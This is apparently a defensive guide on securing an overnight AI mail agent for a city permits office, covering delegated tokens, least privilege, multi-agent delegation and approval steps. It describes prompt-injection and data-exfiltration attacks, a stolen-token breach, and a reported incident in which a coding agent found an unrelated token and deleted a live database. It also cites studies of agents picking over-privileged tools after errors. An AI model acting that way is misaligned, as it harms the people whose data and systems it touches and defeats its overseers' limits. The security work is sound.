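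1. **User sign-in.** Okafor signs in through the city's identity system. OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth, gives the assistant's program a signed confirmation of who has signed in. The program also receives a token that represents Okafor.
2. **Consent.** The identity system asks Okafor whether the agent may read permit files on Okafor's behalf, or checks that an administrator has already agreed to this for all clerks.
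3. **Agent authentication.** The agent's program proves its own identity with a separate credential. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, is one way to supply it. The infrastructure inspects the program that is asking and issues it a short-lived cryptographic identity, so that nobody has to store a password in the program.
4. **A narrower token.** The program sends Okafor's token and its own credential to the city's token service. The service checks both and issues a new token that names Okafor as the user and permits-mail-agent as the party acting. Only the permit database will accept this token, only for reading file 4471, and only until 10:05.
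5. **The check at the receiving system.** The database verifies the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time, confirms that the request is for file 4471, and checks that Okafor and the agent may both read it. It then returns the file and logs both names.

The model is not involved in the last two steps. If hidden text in the file causes it to request the neighbour's file, 4472, the database rejects the request because the token covers only 4471.

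That protection depends on where the file number in the fourth step comes from. If the program copies it from the model's request, a successful injection can obtain a token for 4472, which Okafor and the agent are both allowed to read. The program should take the number from Okafor's selection on screen, which the model can't change. Getting a trustworthy number is harder overnight, when the only one available may be one that a stranger typed into an email. The program could compare the sender's address with the applicant's address on file before asking for a token, although senders can fake addresses.

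Exchanging a token doesn't guarantee a narrower one. The exchange standard lets a program request limited access, but a carelessly configured token service can issue tokens as broad as the ones it receives. An auditor can test this by requesting more access than the original token allowed and checking that the service refuses.

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth for authorisation. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of MCP's authorisation rules ties each token to one server, so a token for the permit database won't work at the payments system. But the paper also cites a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw. The permits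 office should test any MCP server it connects to, because a server can support MCP without having authentication set up correctly.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Older government systems often accept only an API key. As NIST explains, a key does not prove who is presenting it, so anyone who obtains it can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. People also tend to leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an agent's model can read the key, a prompt injection can instruct the model to reveal it.

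Help Net Security's interview distinguishes how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential stays useful. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, can prevent leaks through the agent by adding the credential to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. If the permit database accepted only a fixed key, a proxy would be the only way to keep that key away from the agent.

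A proxy can also create risks. Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request an agent makes is itself a confused deputy. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell them apart in the receiving system's log, which is the main fault of the borrowed login. And if the proxy forwards the user's original token from one service to the next, an attacker could steal it from any of them. The proxy therefore needs to identify each agent separately, apply that agent's limits and send requests only to a fixed list of destinations. It should run on a different machine from the agent, since an attacker who takes over the agent's machine could otherwise take the stored credentials too.

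### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites, to copy data from systems its customers had connected to it. The theft exposed data at more than 700 organisations. Many had linked Drift to their Salesforce customer databases so that it could save details of sales enquiries. Because the tokens were genuine, Salesforce's systems accepted the attackers' requests, and the attackers did not have to guess an employee's password or manipulate an AI model.

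Two protections address this kind of theft, but each has gaps. Short-lived tokens would have given the thief less time, since a token copied with five minutes left works for only those five minutes, while one that lasts for months leaves plenty of time to explore. But at ten files a second (an invented rate), a program could still copy all 900 of the permits office's open files in 90 seconds. An agent that works all night also needs a supply of new tokens, which many systems provide through a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program trades for new access tokens. Thakker calls a refresh token kept beside the agent "a long-lived secret by another name". A thief who takes it as well can keep getting new access tokens until someone cancels the refresh token.

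A sender-bound token works only for the program or machine that received it. With one common method, DPoP, the program holds a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign a fresh proof for every request. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. NIST considers this able to mitigate many kinds of token theft. If Drift's tokens had been bound this way, attackers who copied only the tokens couldn't have used them on their own computers. Binding would not have stopped attackers who also copied the key, or who controlled Drift's servers and sent requests from there. The receiving service must also check the proof, so a customer can't add this protection alone.

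Neither protection limits what a token allows. If a customer had given Drift access to its whole database, anyone who controlled Drift could still have used a bound, five-minute token to open all of it. One supplier would also still have held tokens for hundreds of organisations. The permits office's supplier may hold tokens for many organisations too, so the contract should state where it stores the office's tokens, how long they last, whether they are sender-bound and how quickly it must report a theft.

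On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect identity and access tokens from misuse and exposure to attackers. According to FedScoop, the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, and emphasise verifying tokens, controlling them from issue to expiry, building security in from the start and monitoring continuously. Verification matters most for an agency's own systems, because a token's limits have no effect on a database that doesn't check them.

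### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the permits agent can't read technical drawings and asks a drawings agent to look at the ones in file 4471. The quickest way to give the drawings agent access is for the permits agent to share its own token. The drawings agent then has all of the permits agent's access, and the database's log can't show which of the two opened a file.

Authority should narrow at every step instead:

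| Who holds the authority | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Okafor | Reading and updating 5,000 files |
| The permits agent, acting for Okafor | Reading 380 open files |
| The permits agent, on this task | Reading file 4471 until 10:05 |
| The drawings agent | Reading only the drawings in file 4471 until 10:03 |

A second token exchange can produce the last row. The token service issues the drawings agent a new token and refuses any request that goes beyond the permits agent's own. Another option is a type of token that lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them. With either method, the drawings agent's token should be bound to that agent and record the whole chain from Okafor onwards. A compromised drawings agent could then expose only one applicant's drawings, and investigators could see who had asked for the work. If the office cancels the permits agent's token, the drawings agent's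 token should stop working too.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single act of delegation well but not a chain of them, and that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several steps. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry the details of an authorisation through a series of people and agents and help ensure that the authorisation narrows along the way. Until something like it is widely used, an agency that wants its agents to delegate has to assemble the controls itself or buy a product that provides them. The permits office could avoid the problem for now by not letting its agent delegate.

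### Tests of delegation between agents

In a paper dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far existing tools and standards control delegation. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output. A system passes their test only if a hijacked agent still can't exceed its delegated authority, can't use a stolen credential elsewhere, and leaves a log of who did what. The standard is demanding, but it suits a public mailbox.

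They define four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, stealing and reusing a token, using injected text to gain extra permissions, and taking over an agent further down a chain. From these they derive eight requirements:

- Every agent's authority is traceable to a grant from a person.
- Authority can only narrow when an agent passes it on.
- Tokens are bound to their holders.
- Tokens have short lives.
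- Keys change automatically.
- Cancellations reach the systems that check tokens promptly.
- Logs show any tampering.
- Systems outside the model make every access decision.

The last requirement matters most because, if the model decides what it may do, whoever hijacks the model decides too.

The researchers first built a baseline system in which every agent shared one broad token and the model decided whether each action was allowed. All four attacks succeeded. This was almost certain to happen because the baseline met none of the eight requirements, so it is more useful to know how closely real tools resemble it. The researchers ran LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a live model. They also inspected the code of two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. By default, the three toolkits met none of the requirements.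 MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly met several others, but did nothing to narrow authority when one agent passes work to another.

None of the three toolkits claims to be an access-control system, so the result is more a warning to buyers who assume access control comes built in than a criticism of the toolkits. In one of the researchers' tables, MCP partly meets the requirements for changing keys and cancelling access, but in another it meets neither, and the researchers ask readers to scrutinise individual ratings. Their broader conclusion is firmer, that none of the nine standards they compared met all eight requirements and that there is no standard way yet to combine the standards for agents that delegate to one another.

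The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools, issues a narrower token at each step and checks every request. It blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated cases, a compromised agent at the end of a chain could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated system with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, far less than a model takes to respond.

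The figure of 1.5 reflects the size of the tasks the researchers assigned, so an agency shouldn't expect to reproduce it. The more general result is that the damage depends on the task and no longer on the size of the whole system. The broker only partly blocks the confused deputy, because it stops an agent from going beyond its grant but an attacker can still misuse whatever the grant includes. As the researchers expected, the broker also failed when an attacker could present the victim agent's own identity along with its stolen token. Having both would also let an attacker defeat a sender-bound token in a theft like Drift's.

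Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, connected it to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model. The results show that the known techniques can work together and take little computing time, but not how much work it would take to fit them to a city's 20-year-old permit database. The authors expect running such a system to be a bigger burden than the delay it adds.

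### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn existing identity standards into practical instructions for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, opened the project in February. It consists mostly of questions, such as what information an agent's identity needs to include, how to record delegation from a person, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The last question has no neat answer, and it is the first one an office faces when setting up an agent.

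The paper drew more than 600 responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, made a similar point in its reply to NIST's separate January request on agent security. It described a mismatch between the detailed control people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets with Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, the tenets together call for organisations to:

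- give each agent an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for;
- make each agent traceable to whoever launched it;
- keep access to the minimum, make it temporary and be able to withdraw it;
- involve people when the stakes rise;
- keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to attempt;
- record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering.

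NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to the risk of the agent's work, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires controlled delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and consistent access decisions. The permits office could already do much of this by giving the agent its own account, using short-lived tokens and sending the logs to a system that the agent has no permission to change.

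But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. Until the guide appears, a supplier's claim that its product "meets the NIST tenets" has little value unless the supplier can show how the product handles each one. The tenets are guidance in a blog post, so they add no binding duties to those federal agencies already have under AC-2.

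The NCCoE project page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI" where the February paper's title had "AI". NIST now publishes material and takes comments on a rolling basis instead of setting a fixed comment period, so agencies can still describe problems they meet in practice.

Public offices have an identity problem that most private firms can avoid. An applicant can already give a city password to a personal agent and have it file a permit application, and NIST concedes that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from the person whose login it uses. The February paper set aside outside agents from untrusted sources, at least at first, but the tenets do cover consumer uses, and NIST plans demonstrations of them. For now, the permits office should assume that agents file some of its applications, and should not treat a successful login as proof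 that a person read an application and agreed to its contents.

Agents from other public bodies raise a similar problem. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across agencies. Before a state environmental agency's agent requests a drainage plan from the permits office, the two offices have to agree on how the agent will prove its identity and which official at the environmental agency is responsible for it.

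## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

The permits agent has its own account, but someone must still decide what that account can do in the mailbox and the permit database. Least privilege means basing this access on the agent's task and limiting both its scope and duration. Copying the access of a person who does similar work would be quicker, but if that person were a records clerk in the permits office, the agent might be able to open all 12,000 files.

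### From a task to a list of permissions

Halloran, the owner, knows the work, and the technical administrator knows what each system can restrict, so they should draw up the list of permissions together. They need to:

1. break the task into steps;
2. write down the resource each step uses and the operation it performs there;
3. set a time limit for each permission;
4. deny everything else;
5. run the agent in a trial, logging the permissions it uses and the requests that systems refuse;
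6. remove the permissions it did not use.

Before the trial, the list for the overnight run might look like this (the details are invented):

| Step | Resource | Operation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a message | Unread messages in the shared mailbox | Read | 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Check the applicant's file | The open file that the message concerns | Read | Five minutes |
| Check an inspection date | Inspectors' calendar | Read | 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. |
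| Prepare a reply | Drafts folder of the shared mailbox | Draft | 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Record a missing document | Status of the same file, "awaiting documents" only | Write | Five minutes |

Reading, drafting, writing, deleting, sending and granting access should be six separate permissions because they do different kinds of harm. Reading can expose private information. A bad draft does little damage while it sits in a folder that only staff can open. Writing changes the official file, although staff can correct a wrong status if the database keeps the old one. Staff may be unable to recover a deleted record, and nobody can take back an email that an applicant has read. Granting access is the most dangerous, because an agent that can share a folder or add an account to a group may be able to give itself, or an attacker, the other five.

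Software often bundles these permissions. One mail permission may cover both saving a draft and sending it, and a database's "editor" role may include deletion. If the product doesn't let the office separate them, the office can put a small program between the agent and the product. The program holds the broad permission and lets the agent perform only one operation, such as saving a draft.

Microsoft's guidance from July 2026 recommends limiting permissions by resource, type of data and operation, with separate roles for reading and writing. It also describes how an agent's access tends to grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft gives no data on how often this happens and sells access-control products, but the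 account is plausible because widening a role is much less work than redesigning it.

The time limits are meant to reduce standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not a task is under way. If an agent works only at night, an attacker who takes it over at noon can still use its standing access. Microsoft suggests giving the agent a minimal permanent role and adding temporary access when a task needs more. The system has to end that temporary access automatically, because people can't be relied on to remember to remove it.

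Suppose the trial lasts 14 nights and covers 5,600 messages. The agent never opens the inspectors' calendar because applicants phone about inspection dates, so the administrator removes that permission. The log also shows 210 refused requests for closed files, which the agent made because some applicants asked about earlier permits. Halloran has to decide whether answering those questions is part of the agent's purpose. They make up less than 4% of the messages, so it is probably better to leave them to the clerks than to open another 11,100 files to the agent.

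A short trial can miss seasonal work. If the agent needs fee records only in January, its permission to access them will go unused in an October trial. The administrator should still remove that permission, because Halloran can ask for it in January and let it lapse afterwards.

This procedure can still grant too much access if the agent does the task in an intrusive way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, compares two plans for writing the same report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission on its list, but the task does not, because the first plan would also complete it. Similarly, to find out whether a drainage plan is missing, the permits office's agent could open the applicant's whole file or read only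 the checklist of documents received. The checklist contains no site plans or complaints from neighbours, so the administrator should give the agent only the checklist if the database can provide it separately.

### The overlap rule

At any moment, an agent should be able to do only what its own grant, the user's rights and the current task all allow. In the notation of sets, where ∩ means "only what is in both":

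effective authority = agent's grant ∩ user's rights ∩ task's scope

If no user is involved, the middle term drops out. The permits office shows how much each limit matters:

| What sets the limit | Files within the agent's reach |
|---|---|
| The records clerk's rights, if the agent inherits them | 12,000 |
| The mailbox role | 900 |
| A token for one task | 1 |

Suppose the records clerk asks the agent about file 4471. The clerk can read 12,000 files and the agent 900, but the task covers one, so the overlap is one file. If Okafor asks about a closed file, there is no overlap, so the agent can't open it, though Okafor may be able to open it directly. A prompt injection during either task could reach at most one file, provided the file number in the token doesn't come from the model.

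Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, similarly want systems to check every action, at the time of the request, against both the agent's own identity and the authority someone has delegated to it. They also want agents to work only when a user has delegated the work, which rules out the overnight run as the office has designed it. The office can reasonably depart from this if it compensates by tightening the agent's grant and the task's scope.

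An agent's permissions can change while its request waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose limit is lowered, because of new evidence, after its order is approved but before the order goes out. Shajari's design rejects the order at the last step, although it was within the limit when the agent placed it. The design has been tested only with a simulated broker, but the problem could easily arise elsewhere. If the permits agent queues a status change at 4.55 a.m. and the database is down until 9.10, a clerk may have moved the file to enforcement by then. The database should therefore check the agent's permission again when it applies the change.

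A limit can also be lost between the policy and the system that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the agent's credential allows it to send mail without specifying the recipient, so the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the summary to Bob. Similarly, "may set the status to 'awaiting documents'" could easily become "may update permits" in the database's settings. An auditor can check for this by trying to set a test file to "refused" from the agent's account.

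### Why a written instruction is not a limit

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder described the deletion the next day (Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published an account after recovering the data (Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on the main facts, though each company had reason to blame the other.

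The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single delete request. The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds, by Crane's account, and also made the database's regular backups unavailable.

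PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. A developer's agent at a private company caused this, but an always-on agent in a public agency could cause a similar loss of data overnight, when nobody is there to notice.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a written rule that prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model generates the explanation afterwards. The rule was also about commands for git, a system that tracks versions of code, so strictly it didn't cover storage volumes. Anyone who writes rules for an agent will leave gaps like this, and the agent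 may not follow even the rules that do apply. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

Two studies from 2026 suggest that PocketOS was not just unlucky. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios, including a set on government work, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had wider powers than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The researchers also made ordinary tools fail temporarily, with messages such as a connection error.

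Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed below 10%. Agents were more likely to use high-privilege tools after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one small model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but needless use of high-privilege tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

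In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested two measures on eight models, separately and together, using the same scenarios: an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level after an error, and a label on each tool showing its level of privilege. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, improved the most. It finished 18.8% of tasks without using a powerful tool when given neither measure, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both. With both, it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool.

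Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Without the instruction, it completed only 19.9% of tasks. Stopping would still often be the right way to fail in the permits office, because a clerk would find an unfinished task in the morning but no damage.

These rates don't predict what would happen in a real office, because the researchers designed every scenario so that the powerful tools were unnecessary. Some of the tested models are also dated. For example, Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels. The comparison between conditions is more useful. An instruction helps, so the office should write one, but an auditor should not count it as a control. The office can do better by not giving the agent the powerful tools.

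### Enforcing limits outside the model

The best place to enforce a limit is usually the system that receives the request, because the agent can't reach the data any other way. The PocketOS agent didn't use the tools that Railway had built for agents, which include safety checks. It sent its request straight to Railway's programming interface, which accepted it because the token was valid. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface, according to its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026). The delay works even if the agent ignores its instructions, but it would not help with a leak, because nobody can undo a leak once a file has been read.

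PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live database. But apart from tokens for outside apps acting for a user, Abdelwahab describes Railway's tokens by how much of an account they cover, and doesn't mention one that allowed only domain changes. Before buying, an agency should ask a supplier whether it can limit both what a token can reach and which operations it allows.

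The PocketOS case also shows how an agent can get around the overlap rule, which limits only the credentials that an agency gives it. The PocketOS agent found another credential on the developer's machine. The permits office should therefore run its agent on a machine with no other credentials, and let that machine connect only to the mailbox, the permit database, the token service and the model's supplier. The administrator should search the machine for stray credentials before the trial and after each software update.

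Older systems may not be able to enforce narrow limits. A 20-year-old permit database might offer only "read" and "edit" permissions. The office then needs a policy check, a program that intercepts each tool call and passes it on only if it meets fixed rules. One rule could allow a status change only if the new status is "awaiting documents" and the file number matches the current task. The model cannot change these rules. The database must accept requests only from the policy check, or the agent could bypass the check.

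Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues published in 2025, is an early example of this kind of check for LLM agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, it tests the arguments of each tool call against a policy and requires approval before the policy can be widened. Somebody still has to write the rules for such checks, and a call that looks harmless by itself may be harmful after an earlier one.

Later systems address one or both problems. MiniScope works out which permissions a proposed plan requires and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. According to Parkinson and colleagues, AgenTRIM restricts the tools available at each step. Other systems record the agent's calls so that a rule can take earlier ones into account. Zhou and Zhang point out that all such checks depend on an accurate description of what each tool does. If a supplier changes a tool so that it forwards data to an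 outside service, the old rules may still allow it because its name and arguments look the same. The administrator should therefore review the rules when a tool is updated.

Whichever program enforces the limits should check every call. Microsoft advises that receiving systems do this themselves rather than rely on the program coordinating the agent to have done it. For the permits office, this means only 1,600 checks a night.

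### When nobody can list the agent's needs in advance

The scoping procedure assumes that Halloran can say in advance what the agent will need. That may not be possible, as Booth and colleagues recognised in their questions for NIST. The 210 requests for closed files are a small example, because nobody thought the agent would need those files until applicants asked about old permits.

An agency can give the agent a fixed role, derive permissions for each task, or let the agent request permissions as it works. A fixed role is easy to audit, but it has to cover every task the agent may receive, so most of the access goes unused in any one task. Deriving permissions for each task removes much of that excess, but sometimes withholds something the agent needs. The agent can request missing permissions as it works, but someone has to answer those requests.

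*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared the first two. The study used 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, drawn from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Noyan then trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the required permissions from a task's description, and tested it on the other 100.

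Departmental roles removed 27.9% of the risk points compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Adding the per-task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% slightly overstates the benefit because it includes risk points removed by wrongly withholding those permissions.

| Approach | Access left, out of 31 risk points | Tasks missing a permission | Main cost |
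|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | 22.35 | 2% | Unused access in every task |
| Fixed role plus per-task prediction | 4.85 | 23% | Blocked work |
| Requests during work | Not tested | Not tested | Delay, and someone's time |

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a set level of precision. None of the settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model in the same comparison, but it granted an unnecessary one on 42% of tasks, compared with 23%. An agency can choose which kind of error it prefers, but no model in this study avoids both.

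Narrower permissions might help more than a better predictor. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants, and Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is. In the permits office, this would be like replacing "read the file" with separate permissions for the document checklist and the site plans.

Noyan's results come from one synthetic company, and no agent carried out the tasks, so the 23% is only a rough guide. If it applied to the permits office, 92 of the 400 messages each night would need an extra permission, and nobody is there at 2 a.m. to consider the requests. The office could have the agent leave those messages for the morning, but it would then lose nearly a quarter of the benefit. If clerks approved all 92 each morning without checking them, the limits would do little to restrict the agent.

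Per-task permissions pose another problem for the overnight run. Noyan's predictor relies on a trustworthy task description and, as the paper acknowledges, would grant too many permissions if an attacker altered that description. In the permits office, the only description of each night's task is an email from a stranger. An applicant could write "this request requires access to all neighbouring files", and a predictor might grant that access.

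It would be safer for the office to define a few types of message in advance, such as questions about missing documents or requests for opening hours, and give each type a fixed set of permissions. The model would sort each message into one of these types, and messages that fit none would go to a clerk. The model could still misclassify a dishonest email, but the agent would then have no more than the permissions of the most permissive type, and the mailbox role would still limit what any type could allow.

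Another way to deal with uncertainty, Zhou and Zhang suggest, is to authorise exploration separately from action. The agent could first search an index of open permits that shows only file numbers, applicants' email addresses and document checklists. Once the agent has found the right file, the token service could give it five minutes' access to that file alone, rather than access to 900 full files.

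They also distinguish between information that helps an agent choose among permitted actions and authority to permit more actions. An agent that may already write to Alice can look up her address in a staff directory, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't give it permission to do so. Similarly, an applicant who mentions a closed permit gives the agent a reason to ask for that file, but only Halloran, or someone with the same authority, can let the agent open it.

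### Permissions that are dangerous together

Permissions that are modest on their own can together allow a serious leak. The best-known combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate externally, which the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted text that make the agent send the private data out. This attack fails if any one of the three is missing.

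The permits agent needs the first two. It has to read mail from strangers, and to answer them it has to read files that contain home addresses and site plans. The office can remove only the outward channel, which is the main reason the agent may save a draft but not send it. Whichever actions should wait for a person, the agent's account should have no way to send anything by itself.

An agent can send information outside the office even without permission to send messages. Suppose the permit database automatically emails applicants when the status of their file changes, and includes any note in the file's "reason" field. An agent that can write that note can then send text to the public. Fetching a web page can also leak data, because an agent can put a neighbour's name in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website will see it. A calendar invitation or a comment on a shared document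 could also carry data out. For each write permission, the administrator should ask who or what will read the result. In the permit example, the office could restrict the "reason" field to a short list of fixed phrases.

An agency can also write rules against particular combinations of permissions. Noyan tested three, such as a rule that removed web access from any agent that could also read a database, with exceptions for departments whose work required both. When the per-task predictions were in place, the rules made no difference, because the small model never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the rules on departmental roles alone, to simulate an attacker getting past the predictor. In three departments, the rules reduced the risk points by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. They had no effect in the other three.

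Nearly all of that disruption came from applying the rules too early. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair. They failed because the department's role included both, so the rule removed one before the task began. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after a task has used the first. This should prevent most of the blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested it with a working agent. The permits office could use a strict version that stops an agent from fetching web pages for the rest of a run once it has opened a permit file. The program would also have to clear the agent's memory between runs, or private data from one run could leak in a later one.

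Other systems track data instead of counting permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, which separates planning a task from handling untrusted data, tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy at each tool call. A system like this could let an agent email an applicant about their own file, but block the email if it contained a neighbour's address. This is closer to what an office wants than a ban on sending email. However, the system depends on correct labels for the data, and a single scanned letter in a permit file may mix the applicant's details with the neighbours' complaints.

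The three ingredients can also be spread across several agents. Suppose the city later adds a notices agent, which reads the "notes" field in permit files and emails reminders to applicants. It never reads a stranger's email, so its permissions look safe. But if the permits agent can write to that field, an injected instruction could make the permits agent copy a neighbour's details into the notes of the attacker's own file. The notices agent would then email them to the attacker. Microsoft recommends analysing permissions in aggregate for this sort of reason, and Booth and colleagues ask a related question: how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. Before the city approves the notices agent, someone should check the registry for every other agent that can write to the data it reads.

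## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

The permits agent can save a reply, but its account can't send one, so someone has to decide how replies get sent. For each type of action, an agency can choose auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking a person first, or an approval step, which holds the action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The approval step is enforced outside the model.

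Deciding whether an action must wait for a person matters most when the agent sends or shares something, because others can see the result. Examples include sending an email or invitation, posting a public comment, submitting a form and changing a file's permissions. These actions should wait for a person's approval unless the agency has made a specific exception.

### Sorting actions

Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise. Otherwise an attacker could use an injected instruction to tell the agent that a particular email needed no approval. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the agent can ask for more approvals than the rules require, but never fewer.

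The agencies' test rates actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the least useful of these for a public mailbox. Estimates of it come from earlier runs, in which nearly all the mail was honest, but an attacker who finds wording that works can make a rare error happen every time. Who can see the result is a better criterion. Likelihood is still useful for deciding how many automatic actions staff should check afterwards.

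Halloran and the technical administrator can ask three questions about each action:

1. Will anyone see the result, apart from staff who may already see the information in it?
2. Can staff completely undo the action before it does harm?
3. Could a single mistake seriously affect someone's rights, money or safety?

An action may run without approval only if the answers are no, yes and no. If nobody knows the answer to one of the questions, the action waits. In the permits office, this gives the following rules (the examples are invented):

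| Action | Who can see the result | Can staff undo it? | What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a message or open file | Nobody new | There is no change to undo | Injected text reaches the model | Runs, within the agent's permissions |
| Drafting a reply | Clerks | Yes | A clerk trusts a wrong draft | Runs |
| Adding an internal note | Clerks | Yes, if the database keeps old versions | A clerk acts on a false note | Runs, if the note is marked as the agent's and alerts nobody outside |
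| Changing a file's status | Clerks, and perhaps the applicant | Only partly | A legal deadline stops | Waits |
| Sending an email | The applicant and anyone the applicant forwards it to | No | The office gives wrong advice or reveals private data | Waits |
| Sending a calendar invitation | Everyone invited | Staff can cancel the meeting but not the notice | An applicant takes a day off for an inspection that isn't happening | Waits |
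| Sharing a file | Anyone the new permission covers | Staff can close access but not retrieve copies | A neighbour's site plan leaks | Waits |
| Posting publicly | Everyone | Staff can delete the post but not copies of it | The whole city gets wrong information | Waits |
| Submitting a web form | The organisation that receives it | Rarely | The office makes a false statement | Waits |
| Deleting a record | Nobody, which makes the loss hard to notice | Only from a backup | The office loses an official record | Waits |

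The agent has no tools for invitations, public posts, web forms or deletion, and it probably doesn't need any. The rules cover these actions because the city has other agents and somebody will eventually ask for one of these tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add a stricter rule for deleting logs and audit records, under which the system should quarantine any such request until a person reviews and approves it.

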